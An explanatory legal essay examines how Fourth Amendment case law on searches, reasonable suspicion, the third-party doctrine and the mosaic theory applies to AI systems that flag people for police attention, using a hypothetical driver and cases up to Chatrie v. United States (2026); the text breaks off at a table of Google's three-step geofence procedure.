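# How the law on aggregated surveillance applies to AI systems that flag people as suspicious

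## What police need before they may search or stop someone

Suspicion generation is the use of software to pick out people for police attention when no reported crime points to them. The software uses records that police and companies already keep in bulk, such as license plates, phone locations and card payments. In the United States, the main legal check on the practice is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and sets conditions for warrants. Judges worked out most of the rules under it in cases where an officer watched one person or asked one company for one customer's file. It is unsettled how far those rules apply to software that goes through everyone's records at once.

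A hypothetical home-care worker illustrates the rules. Every other Thursday she leaves her mid-sized city at five in the morning, drives 180 miles up the interstate to a larger city, stays ninety minutes and comes home by back roads. Plate readers, which are cameras that record license plates with the time and place, log her car at eleven points. Software compares these records with ordinary traffic, scores her trips as similar to a drug courier's and alerts a patrol officer. No report of any crime mentions her or her car. She is visiting her brother at a rehabilitation clinic, and she takes back roads home because the interstate is congested by mid-morning.

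Police have traditionally started with a crime and then looked for a suspect. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a Supreme Court decision about phone records, the crime was a robbery. The victim, Patricia McDonough, described the robber and a 1975 Monte Carlo to the Baltimore police, and then began to get threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Eleven days after the robbery, officers spotted a man and a car that fit her description, traced the license plate to Michael Lee Smith, and had the phone company record the numbers dialed from his home. The robbery justified each of these steps. It was what investigators call a predicate, a known or reasonably suspected crime that justifies opening an investigation of someone.

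Some newer methods still begin with a predicate but not a suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) gives the example of an arson in which investigators know the time and address but have no name, so they ask a technology company which users searched for that address in the fifteen days before the fire. This is a reverse search, which starts from a place, time or keyword and looks for the people who match it. Ali Ansari's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, in The Regulatory Review, also includes behavioral patterns among the possible starting points. The driver's alert starts from such a pattern, but police have no known crime to connect it to.

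The Fourth Amendment governs searches and seizures, so it doesn't require police to have a factual basis for merely taking an interest in someone. Whether the driver has a constitutional complaint therefore depends on whether, and when, someone searched or seized her.

### What counts as a search

Police conduct a "search" in the constitutional sense when they physically intrude on a protected place or thing to get information, or when they breach an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Justice Elena Kagan restated both tests in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), a ruling on phone-location records. Nobody touched the driver's car, so she can rely only on the privacy test.

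The privacy test for what counts as a search comes from the case of Charles Katz, whom federal agents suspected of passing gambling information by phone to clients in other states. The agents attached a listening device to the outside of the public booth he used, without entering it. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see him in it. The National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States (1967)* excerpts Justice Potter Stewart's answer that Katz had wanted to shut out "the uninvited ear", not the eye. Justice John Harlan's concurrence supplied the test that courts have used since, which requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to call that expectation reasonable.

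Stewart also wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". State law requires the driver to display her plate, and according to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts have typically found no protected privacy interest in a openly displayed plate. One camera reading is therefore very unlikely to be a search. Her better argument is that the accumulated readings are a search. This depends on the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search.

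Justice Neil Gorsuch, who would abandon the test, objected in *Chatrie* that nobody knows whether "reasonable" describes the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to have. On the first reading, the driver's protection shrinks with every new camera, because people who know about the cameras stop expecting not to be recorded. Justice Thurgood Marshall raised this problem in his dissent in *Smith*. He wrote that officials could announce that they would monitor random samples of private calls, and the announcement itself would remove any expectation of privacy in them. He would have asked which risks people should have to bear "in a free and open society". Kagan's majority opinion in *Chatrie* leans toward Marshall's view without adopting a formula. She relied on the Amendment's historical purposes, which include placing obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance".

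### Warrants, and why a general one is void

A search is lawful if it is reasonable. When police are looking for evidence of a crime, that ordinarily means they need a warrant from a judge or magistrate who has no stake in the investigation. There are exceptions for emergencies and a few other situations.

The conditions for a warrant grew out of a colonial dispute over searches. The Heritage Foundation's *Warrant Clause* recounts the Writs of Assistance Case of 1761, in which Boston merchants challenged warrants that let the Crown's agents search any place where they thought smuggled goods might be. James Otis, representing the merchants, argued that the common law banned such "general warrants", but he lost. Historians generally agree that the framers wrote his argument into the Constitution, along with the results of two English cases, *Wilkes* and *Entick*. A friend-of-the-court brief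 in *Chatrie* by Owsley (2026) defines a general warrant at common law as one that failed to specify the suspect, the building or the items sought.

The Fourth Amendment allows a warrant only on probable cause and only if it specifically describes the place to search and the persons or things to seize. Probable cause is a fair probability that evidence will turn up in the place searched or, for an arrest, that the person committed a crime. The Heritage Foundation traces that wording to *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). It traces an older definition to *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), under which police need information that would lead "a man of reasonable caution" to believe that someone has committed or is committing an offense. The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for probable cause. The warrant's description must be specific so that the search is no wider than its justification, and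 judges usually check the area and time span a warrant covers. Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that judges must also consider the technology in surveillance cases.

Suppose the patrol officer wants a warrant to search the driver's phone. He has to swear to an offense and explain why evidence of it is probably on the phone, but he can offer only that she drives north at dawn every second Thursday. A magistrate should refuse. A warrant for every plate record in the state, to see whose travel looks odd, would be worse, because it would name neither a suspect nor a crime. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes Okello Chatrie's lawyers describing general warrants as instruments that let the government "search first and develop suspicions later". The alert came about in much the same way. But the ban on general warrants helps the driver only if police needed a warrant.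 If running software over plate records is not a search, they don't need one, and no magistrate reviews how broad the inquiry was.

### Reasonable suspicion

Police may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard than probable cause. They need specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in crime. The standard comes from a case in which nobody had reported anything, as with the driver.

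In October 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, noticed two strangers, John Terry and Richard Chilton, on a street corner. LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)* quotes his testimony that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He watched for ten to twelve minutes as they took turns walking past the same store window, peering in and returning to confer, about a dozen trips in all. A third man joined them briefly. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he followed them and asked their names. After a mumbled reply, he took hold of Terry, patted down his overcoat and felt a pistol. Chilton had a revolver. An Ohio court convicted both of carrying concealed weapons, and the Supreme Court upheld Terry's conviction by eight votes to one.

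Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion in *Terry v. Ohio*, reprinted in edited form in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, treats any restraint on a person's freedom to walk away as a seizure. An officer must justify the intrusion with "specific and articulable facts" and the rational inferences he draws from them. A judge then asks whether those facts would have satisfied a reasonably cautious person that the action was appropriate. The judge gives weight to the officer's experience but not to a hunch, and may consider together acts that are innocent on their own. The majority ruled only on the frisk for weapons. Justice Harlan, concurring, insisted that a frisk depends on the officer's right to make the stop. Courts now require reasonable suspicion of a crime for the stop and a reasonable belief that the person is armed for the frisk.

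Justice William O. Douglas, the only dissenter, objected that the police now had more power over seizures than judges, who still needed probable cause to authorize one.

Under *Terry*, suspicion need not begin with a reported crime, since McFadden formed his own from what he saw. But he could name the crime he feared and explain how each observation fitted it. An officer who knows only that a system scored the car highly cannot do that. If the alert lists the trips, the officer has specific facts, and the argument moves to whether they suggest drug running or merely a regular appointment. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Court considered whether resemblance to a courier profile adds anything to such facts. The scale also differs, because McFadden needed a quarter of an hour to watch two people and could not have used his method on the whole of Cleveland.

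Much of what the officer might do does not require reasonable suspicion under *Terry*. He may walk up to the driver at a gas pump and ask where she has been. Harlan noted in his concurrence, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*, that anyone may put questions to anyone else, and she may ignore him and leave. Pulling her over is a seizure, but he may be able to do that without relying on the alert if he sees her commit a traffic violation. *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) then limits how long he may hold her. In that case, a Nebraska officer finished writing a warning and then held the motorist for a drug dog. The Court found the delay unlawful because a traffic stop may last only as long as handling the violation requires. To hold her longer and look for drugs, he needs reasonable suspicion of drugs.

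### Records that a company holds

The software may also draw on the driver's card payments and phone records, which companies hold. Under the third-party doctrine, which applies to these records, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company or another person.

The doctrine comes mainly from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). After firemen found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a Georgia warehouse rented to Mitch Miller, federal agents served subpoenas on his two banks, which showed them his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Court held that he had no protected interest in these papers because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily exposed their contents to bank employees. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk" that the person he confides in will pass the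 information to the government, even if he confided it for a limited purpose. The Court reached this result even though a federal statute required the banks to keep the records.

Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers Smith had dialed. It reasoned that he had conveyed them to the phone company's equipment and so "assumed the risk" that the company would reveal them to the police. Stewart, dissenting, thought a list of the numbers a person calls could easily reveal the most intimate details of a life. Marshall, also dissenting, objected that assuming a risk implies a choice, and for many people the telephone had become a necessity.

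Both men were already suspects when police asked for their records, and the requests were narrow. Powell wrote in a footnote to *Miller* that the Court was not dealing with a "wide-ranging inquiry" into intimate matters at the unreviewed discretion of officials. Software that scans every customer's payments for odd patterns looks much more like that kind of inquiry than like the request in *Miller*. But the footnote left open whether such an inquiry would be lawful, and the Court's reasoning about risk, read literally, would apply equally to a million depositors.

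The majority in *Chatrie* has since refused to apply the doctrine to phone-location records, reasoning that they reveal far more than bank slips or dialed numbers and that users do not share them in any ordinary sense. Gorsuch asked whether his colleagues meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial". The majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so police need a warrant or an exception to get the driver's phone-location history, but the Constitution does not require either for her card payments. Congress partly filled that gap with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, a response to *Miller*. According to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the law generally requires federal agencies to give customers notice and a chance to object before a bank discloses their records.

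### Collection, query and action

A court or legislature could set limits at three points: when cameras and companies record the driver (collection), when police or their software search and analyze the records (query), and when an officer acts against her because of the alert (action).

A limit on collection protects everyone who passes a camera, including people the software never flags. It also hinders investigations the most, because detectives lose records they would want after a robbery. Existing doctrine gives such a limit little support. License plates are in plain view, and *Miller* treated a bank's keeping of records, even when required by law, as not invading the depositor's rights.

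The law on queries is changing. *Chatrie* treated the search as occurring when police acquired the location data, not when Google stored it. The driver's case is harder because a police department that runs its own cameras already has the records and doesn't need to request them from a company. It is unsettled whether analyzing data that police lawfully hold can itself be a search. The question has become pressing, as the Congressional Research Service reports that one vendor offers police AI tools that find vehicles by a phrase such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". A rule on queries could require officers to name a crime (a predicate) before searching. That would block the driver's alert but still let the robbery detective search.

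The law is most developed on what happens when police act on a flag, because a judge can question the officer and apply the standard from *Terry*. But this review comes only after software has gone through everybody's movements, and it covers only searches and seizures. Under *Terry*, police need no reason to follow the driver's car, note that she visits a clinic or keep her name on a list for next time, because these are not seizures.

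### What the driver can do afterwards

The usual remedy for an unlawful search is suppression, which means the judge keeps the evidence out of the criminal trial. A large exception, under *United States v. Leon* (1984), is that evidence may be admitted if officers relied in good faith on a defective warrant. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated his rights but admitted the location data under this exception.

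Suppressing evidence also helps only people who are prosecuted. Warren conceded, in the text that Oregon State University reprints, that the rule is "powerless" where police have no interest in prosecuting, and he specifically had in mind street harassment of Black Americans. In the case he was deciding, McFadden patted down all three men in Cleveland, and the police took them to the station. McFadden found nothing on the third, Katz (no relation to the gambler Katz), and the police charged only the other two, so Katz had no evidence to suppress. Judges mainly see searches that turned something up, so if software flags many innocent people, most of its errors never come before them.

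Someone who never faces charges can instead sue for damages under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that covers state and local officers who violate the Constitution. But officers have qualified immunity unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, which is difficult to show for a new kind of software, and a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A plaintiff also has to find out what the officers did. Miller learned of the subpoenas because prosecutors used his checks against him, and the Court dismissed the banks' silence in another footnote as "a neglect without legal consequences". If the officer stops the driver for an unsignaled lane change, finds nothing and lets her go with a warning, the warning will not mention the alert, and she will have no reason to ask for the records that would show it.

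## Long-term location tracking: Jones, Carpenter and the mosaic theory

Police learn almost nothing from one photograph of the driver's license plate, but they can work out from a dated series, taken every other Thursday for five months, that she has regular business near a rehabilitation clinic. The Supreme Court was first asked in 1983 whether that difference matters under the Fourth Amendment, and it put off deciding.

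### The beeper and the dragnet

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers had reason to believe that a man named Armstrong was buying chloroform to make illegal drugs. They arranged with the seller to hide a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container he bought. They followed the car carrying it, partly by eye and partly by the beeper's signal, and traced the container to Knotts's secluded cabin in Wisconsin. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, they obtained a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

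The justices held that tracking the car was not a search. They reasoned that someone who drives on public roads has "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" his route, his stops and his destination. Officers could have learned the same things by tailing the car, and the beeper only made the job easier. Knotts warned that this reasoning would let the government watch any citizen around the clock without a judge's knowledge. The Court replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, it could decide then whether "different constitutional principles" applied.

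In ordinary speech, a dragnet catches many people at once. But the judges who first took up this reservation applied it to long-term police surveillance of one man, and that choice shaped later law.

### Twenty-eight days in Antoine Jones's Jeep

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2012) describes the investigation of Antoine Jones, who owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and Lawrence Maynard, who managed it. In 2004 a federal and local task force began to suspect them of running a large cocaine ring. Investigators tapped phones, used informants and pointed a camera at the club's front door. They also got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove. The warrant required them to install the tracker within ten days and in the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. The government therefore had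 to defend the tracking as warrantless.

For 28 days the device reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, every seven seconds while the Jeep was moving, and produced more than 2,000 pages of data. The records showed Jones visiting a stash house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The trial judge excluded only the readings from inside Jones's garage and, following *Knotts*, admitted the rest, and a jury convicted Jones.

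The federal appeals court in Washington reversed Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg read *Knotts* as covering single journeys and treated a month of GPS tracking as the kind of dragnet surveillance that the Supreme Court had left for a later case. He reasoned that Jones had not exposed the whole month's movements to the public, because a stranger might see any one trip but the likelihood that one stranger would see all of them was "essentially nil".

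The government could still answer that Jones had exposed the whole month by exposing every part of it. Ginsburg replied that the whole reveals things that no part does, such as what a person does repeatedly, never does, or does in sequence. One trip to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later changes its meaning. This argument is the core of the mosaic theory. Ginsburg found support in a 1989 Supreme Court decision that let the FBI withhold criminal rap sheets from the press even though each conviction was already public in some courthouse. He took the mosaic metaphor from the government, which had often argued in national security cases that harmless documents could form a damaging picture once assembled.

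The argument closely fits the driver's alternate Thursdays, but unlike in Jones's case, nobody had chosen to follow her when the cameras recorded her car.

### Five votes and no holding

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *U.S. v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that police had searched Jones, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five, reasoned that by attaching the tracker, officers had physically intruded on an "effect", the Jeep, to get information, which was a search however long the tracking lasted. This reasoning would not protect the driver, since no officer touched her car.

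Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, thought it didn't matter that police had attached the tracker to the car. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Society therefore expected that police would not, and mostly could not, "secretly monitor and catalogue" every movement of someone's car for a very long time. He accepted that short-term tracking was lawful under *Knotts*, but considered long-term tracking a search when investigating most offenses, though perhaps not "extraordinary" ones. He set no limit in days and said only that police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks.

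Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion and also wrote a concurrence, which made her the fifth justice to support the aggregation argument. She asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that lets it learn, "more or less at will", their political and religious beliefs and their sexual habits. She also doubted that the third-party doctrine suits an age in which people give companies so much information while doing everyday tasks.

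The two concurrences in *Jones* apply differently to software that flags people as suspicious. Alito's test depends on what people expect police to do, so it is open to Marshall's objection in *Smith* that those expectations can shrink. The test still helps the driver in one way, because it allows more tracking for more serious offenses, and police have no offense to investigate in her case. Sotomayor's test depends on how much power the government has gained, so it is a better fit for software that can pull up anyone's movements.

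Scalia saw problems with this. He asked how courts should treat two days of monitoring a suspected dealer in stolen electronics, or six months of monitoring a suspected terrorist, and left those "vexing problems" for a case that required an answer. Such a case was already developing. Kerr reports that prosecutors who wanted to retry Jones without the GPS data turned to four months of location records from his phone company, which they had obtained without going near his Jeep.

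### Carpenter and 127 days of phone records

Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a string of robberies. The FBI had learned the phone numbers of several suspects, and prosecutors asked judges to order the phone companies to hand over cell-site records, which are time-stamped logs of the towers a phone has connected to. Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) summarizes the governing statute as requiring only "reasonable grounds" for believing the records were relevant and material to an investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. According to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), prosecutors sought 152 days of records from MetroPCS, which produced 127, and seven days from Sprint, which produced two. The records gave the government 12,898 location points, about 101 a day, and placed Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies.

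The appeals court upheld Carpenter's conviction on third-party grounds because he had shared his location with the carriers. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *SCOTUS Rules Police Need Warrant for Cell Phone Location Data*. Chief Justice John Roberts built on the *Jones* concurrences and held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements. Police now generally need a warrant for cell phone location records, and the statute's lower standard is not enough.

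Roberts also had to explain why the third-party doctrine didn't decide the case. He relied on several features of the records:

- They are deeply revealing. Carpenter's lawyers pointed out, as Outside the Beltway's *Supreme Court Rules That Cell Phone Site Data Is Protected* reports, that the data showed whether he had slept at home on a given night and whether he had gone to his usual church on Sunday.
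- They are deep, broad and comprehensive. Carriers kept them for up to five years and for every customer, so police could reconstruct the past movements of someone they had never thought of following at the time.
- Their collection is automatic and hard to escape. A phone logs its location without any act by the owner beyond switching it on, and Roberts thought a phone indispensable to taking part in modern society.

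Because of this last feature, Roberts did not think Carpenter had voluntarily assumed the risk of disclosure, although the Court had said that Miller and Smith had.

Chief Justice John Roberts called the *Carpenter* decision narrow. The Court held that obtaining seven days of cell-site records, the period prosecutors had requested from Sprint, was a search. Roberts declined to say whether some shorter period would escape the Fourth Amendment. Justice Anthony Kennedy complained in dissent that the opinion did not explain how to set a threshold for other kinds of data. Roberts also reserved judgment on live tracking and on "tower dumps", lists of every phone that connected to a given tower during a set interval. He left *Smith* and *Miller* in place and said that the ruling did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras or business records that happen to reveal location.

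Much of the driver's file comes from sources that Roberts left outside the holding. Plate readers are cameras, though whether they are "conventional" ones is open to argument, and card payments are business records. Her Thursday trips would also produce far fewer location records than Carpenter's phone did, about a hundred over the same 127 days at eleven readings a trip. But it helps her that Roberts stressed that the government could now track everyone, including people not under investigation, and that police did not need to know in advance whom they wanted to follow. This passage is the best basis in *Carpenter*, if there is one, for extending the decision to suspicion generation.

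Alito dissented, although he had written the opinion in *Jones* on which the majority relied. He distinguished ordering a company to produce its own records from having officers track a man themselves, and he predicted "a blizzard of litigation". Despite the ruling, the appeals court upheld Carpenter's convictions again in 2019 because the agents had relied in good faith on the statute.

In both *Jones* and *Carpenter*, police were well into an investigation and already had a suspect when they used the tracker or obtained the phone records. The Court was deciding how much police may learn about a man they have reasons to watch. A warrant requirement was workable because investigators could name him and the crime. No valid warrant could cover a scan of everyone's plate records, so treating such a scan as a search subject to the warrant requirement would amount to banning it. That result appeals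 to critics of the practice but gives courts a reason to hesitate.

Measuring surveillance by days of tracking per person makes sense when police follow one man, but an AI system may need only a few readings of each car to decide which ones look odd. A seven-day threshold might therefore never apply to it, even if it covered millions of people.

### Kerr's objections to the mosaic theory

Kerr, who gave the mosaic theory its usual name in a blog post on the day of the *Maynard* ruling, accepts the theory's purpose but thinks courts should reject it. When technology gives police or criminals a large new advantage, courts have often adjusted the rules to restore the earlier balance. Kerr calls this equilibrium-adjustment, and he considers *Maynard* a clumsy attempt at it.

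Courts have traditionally judged an investigation step by step. If an officer in an apartment moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a judge decides separately whether each act is a search. Under the mosaic theory, judges must instead consider the steps together, even if none is a search on its own, so they need a rule for when the combination becomes one. Kerr found three such rules in *Maynard* and *Jones*. Judge Ginsburg asked what a stranger might see, Justice Alito asked what police might be expected to do, and Justice Sotomayor asked what the government could learn at will.

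The obvious difficulty is deciding how long is too long. If 28 days is, Kerr asks, what about 14, or 3.6? A tracker that switches on for one hour a day over four weeks could be counted as 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours. If police tracked someone for five days, gave up, and returned a few years later for three more, a court with a seven-day limit would have to decide whether the earlier days still count. A week of tracking also shows much less about a man who rarely drives than about one who drives for hours every day.

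Courts would also have to decide which surveillance tools count toward a mosaic and how to add them together. Kerr lists phone records, drones, plate cameras and officers on foot, and notes that credit card statements and email addresses can also reveal a person's life without showing their location. If six days of GPS tracking overlap with three days of cell-site records and one day of watching in person, a court could count ten days or six. If state police follow a man for five days and federal agents follow him for another five a little later, a court has to decide whether to count the two investigations together. For AI systems, how to combine sources is the most serious question on Kerr's list, because combining sources is their purpose. The driver's plate readings, card payments and phone records may each fall short of a search, and no court has decided how to add them up.

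The hardest question for judges and officers is how to apply the mosaic theory in advance. A warrant must describe the place to search, but a mosaic combines information from wherever the suspect goes. Probable cause must also be tied to something specific, and Kerr cites a Maryland magistrate who refused a warrant to locate a fugitive because the man's whereabouts were not themselves evidence of a crime. An officer without a warrant cannot tell on the second day whether he will still be tracking on the eighth. Kerr asks whether, if he is, the evidence from day two becomes unlawful in retrospect. Courts unsure where the line falls may also excuse officers who cross it in good faith, which would leave the rule with little effect.

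Kerr thinks courts should treat a surveillance technique as either always a search or never one. His model is *Katz*, where the Court protected phone calls from bugging, however long it lasted. Where courts find no search, he would leave regulation to legislatures, and he worries that a vague constitutional rule would discourage them from acting.

### Replies, and an attempt to compute the threshold

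Defenders of the theory at first gave short answers. One group of scholars wrote that resolving such puzzles "is why we have judges". Kerr replied that if experts in the field cannot say how a rule would work, confidence in judges is no substitute. Law professor Christopher Slobogin proposed specific limits, such as twenty minutes and forty-eight hours for different kinds of surveillance, but as a statute rather than a reading of the Constitution. A Cato Institute commentary on *Maynard* described Kerr's objections as forceful but concluded that some shift toward the mosaic view was necessary, much as courts had once needed to stop tying privacy to property.

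*Carpenter* weakened Kerr's argument in one respect, because the Court set a usable rule for one technology. Investigators now know that they need a warrant to obtain a week of cell-site records. The questions Kerr raised in 2012 about combining sources are still open.

Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, three computer scientists and a law professor, offered a more ambitious reply in *When Enough Is Enough* (2014). They argued that machine learning could show the point at which collected location data becomes a mosaic. Machine learning software finds patterns in one set of data and uses them to make predictions about another. Their argument started from evidence that people's movements are regular and distinctive. One study of cell phone records put the predictability of human movement at 93 percent, and another found that four rough location points were enough to single out 95 percent of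 people.

Their method begins with a question about someone, such as whether he is married. An analyst trains a program on location data from people whose answer is known, then measures how often it gets the answer right after one day of monitoring, two days, and so on. Accuracy is then plotted against time. They argue that a mosaic forms where the curve bends sharply upward, because police have begun to learn much more from each additional hour than they did before. Mathematically, the bend is a jump in the second derivative, the rate at which the curve's slope is changing. They illustrate this with an invented curve that bends at about 108 hours, or four and a half days.

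Bellovin and colleagues add a test of how confident the prediction must be. If a program gives an answer with probability *p*, they calculate how many answers remain plausible as *l* = ⌊1/*p*⌋, meaning one divided by *p*, rounded down. A 40 percent probability that a suspected dealer picked up drugs in San Francisco gives *l* = 2, which leaves some doubt about where he went. Above 50 percent, *l* falls to 1, and they would find a violation of privacy if the Constitution also protects the fact. To decide which facts are protected, they start with the home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Court held that agents had searched a house when they measured its heat from outside with a thermal imager, because they had used "sense-enhancing technology" to learn about the interior. Bellovin and colleagues treat machine learning as the same kind of technology. If software could infer from a couple's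 movements that they slept in separate rooms, police would have learned something they could otherwise have discovered only by going inside.

The 50 percent line is flawed when used alone, because most people in the United States were born there, and a program that has monitored nobody can guess "American-born" and be right more than half the time. The test would have to measure improvement over such a guess. The bends in the curve are more informative, but they come at different times for different questions. In the main experiment that Bellovin and colleagues cite, accuracy improved sharply after five days for identifying someone's partner, after about 20 days for telling whether the person was American-born, and after about five weeks and again after about 27 weeks for identifying the person's ethnicity. Bellovin and colleagues acknowledge that the answer varies with the question, the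 algorithm and the training data, and that courts would have to revisit it every few years.

Bellovin's blog post *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) later gave a single figure, drawing "a tentative line at about one week". He chose a week because people's lives repeat weekly, so where someone is today is a good guide to where they will be in seven days. He conceded that this was not firm and that experiments on legally interesting questions had yet to be done.

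The Living Library reports that Kerr rejected the one-week argument in a post. beSpacific's *Enough is Enough* gives the post's title as "No, machine learning doesn't resolve how the mosaic theory applies". The legal tests concern different questions from the science. Judge Ginsburg asked about strangers, Alito about police habits and Sotomayor about government power, and none of them asked how accurately software could predict anything. Bellovin's weekly rhythm is also about predicting where a person will be, which is different from discovering a troubled marriage or a visit to a clinic. *Carpenter* later used seven days as well, but this is a coincidence.

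The paper's broader idea holds up better than its number. Bellovin and colleagues measure an intrusion by what software can infer, which makes more sense for AI systems than counting days because a better algorithm can infer more from the same records. One awkward consequence, which they accept, is that police could cross the constitutional line by upgrading their software, without collecting anything new.

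### Is analysis alone a search?

The agents in *Jones* and *Carpenter* obtained data they did not have before. When police run their own plate readers, a driver's challenge depends on whether analyzing data the police already hold can itself be a search.

Kerr describes the traditional view that analyzing lawfully acquired information is not itself a search. Courts have applied the Fourth Amendment when the government acquires information and have mostly left its later analysis alone. If the information was never protected, studying it invades nothing. The New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2008 when it held that an officer who looks someone up in a database of criminal records does not conduct a search. If the information was protected, the lawful search that produced it has already ended the owner's privacy in it. Detectives have also always combined scraps of information to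 get from a hunch to probable cause, and a rule that turned careful thinking about a file into a search would be strange.

The argument that analyzing data already collected can itself be a search begins with the *Jones* concurrences. Alito objected to police who "catalogue" movements and Sotomayor to a government that has them "aggregated", and Kerr himself observes that these verbs describe what happens after collection. Other cases also offer some support. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), about drug tests for railroad workers, the Court called the chemical analysis of a blood sample a further invasion of privacy, separate from drawing the blood. In *Riley v. California* (2014), police had lawfully taken a phone from a man they arrested, but the Court still required a warrant to look through it. In a footnote, the Court left open whether inspecting aggregated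 digital information is a search in other circumstances. According to emptywheel's *Riley Meets the Dragnet* (2014), Kerr read the footnote as a reference to the mosaic question.

These precedents help the driver less than they seem to. The blood and the phone held facts that nobody in government had yet seen and that their owners had kept private, while each plate reading records something any passerby could observe. The software adds an inference, and *Carpenter* gives the driver some support on that point. The government argued that cell-site records were too imprecise to place Carpenter at a scene without further deduction, and Roberts answered that drawing an inference does not insulate a search. But he was describing records that police had obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court has never held that analyzing records police lawfully gathered themselves is, on its own, a search.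 Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, treats automated analysis of police data as an intrusion in its own right.

If American courts did the same, they would need a way to distinguish such analysis from ordinary clerical work, since a clerk who sorts parking tickets by plate number is also analyzing data. Kerr asks whether any processing would count or only processing above some level of complexity, and nobody has offered a convincing measure.

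An unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), proposes a way around the choice. It distinguishes "subject-based" data mining, which assembles information about someone police already suspect, from "pattern-based" data mining, which searches everyone's data for suspicious patterns. Pattern-based mining is another name for suspicion generation. The note argues that existing law leaves it largely outside the Fourth Amendment, because the data is either public or held by companies. Like Kerr, the note is skeptical of the mosaic theory, which it argues would need something like a points system. It bases its proposal instead on the Supreme Court's cases on drug-sniffing dogs.

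The Court has held that walking a trained dog around luggage or a lawfully stopped car is not a search. The dog encounters private smells but reacts only to contraband, and nobody opens the bag until it alerts. The note derives four conditions under which software could be treated the same way. The software must use only lawfully obtained data and recognize only illegal activity. No human may look at the private information until the software has established probable cause, and the software must seldom flag the innocent. For the third condition, the note adopts another of Kerr's arguments, that a search happens only when a person sees the result, not when a computer processes the data. As a further safeguard, the note places a magistrate between the alert and the officer.

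The driver's alert would fail at least two of these conditions. Software that matches travel patterns detects a woman driving north at dawn, which is lawful, rather than detecting drugs as a dog does, and its alert discloses her private routine. The alert also went straight to a patrol officer, without a magistrate or anything near probable cause. The analogy probably works for a narrow class of systems, such as one that matches plates against a list of stolen cars, but not for those that infer crime from ordinary conduct.

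The note also admits that a sophisticated program, unlike a dog, might work out a person's sexual orientation or membership in a political group as an intermediate step toward a prediction. Its partial answer is that this matters less if no human ever sees the intermediate result. That may protect the person from embarrassment, but police could still stop her because of her religion or politics. The note concedes that even its carefully designed algorithm would leave everyone under some surveillance without individual suspicion. It concludes that giving up pattern-based mining altogether is a fair subject for public debate but "hardly a constitutional necessity".

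## Finding a suspect from phone locations: Chatrie v. United States (2026)

In *Jones* and *Carpenter*, police had a suspect and wanted to know where he had been. In 2019, detectives in Midlothian, Virginia, knew where and when a robbery had happened but not who had committed it, so they asked Google whose phones had been there. The resulting case, *Chatrie v. United States*, is closer to suspicion generation than the earlier location cases because the search began with people nobody suspected.

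### From nineteen accounts to one man

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man handed a credit union teller a note demanding $100,000. When she said she did not have access to that much, he drew a gun, had the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing more for weeks.

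On June 14 the police applied to a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a set boundary at a set time. The boundary was a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union, and it included the church. Google had the data because of Location History, an optional service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had earlier worked out with law enforcement for such requests.

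| Step | What Google gave the police | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

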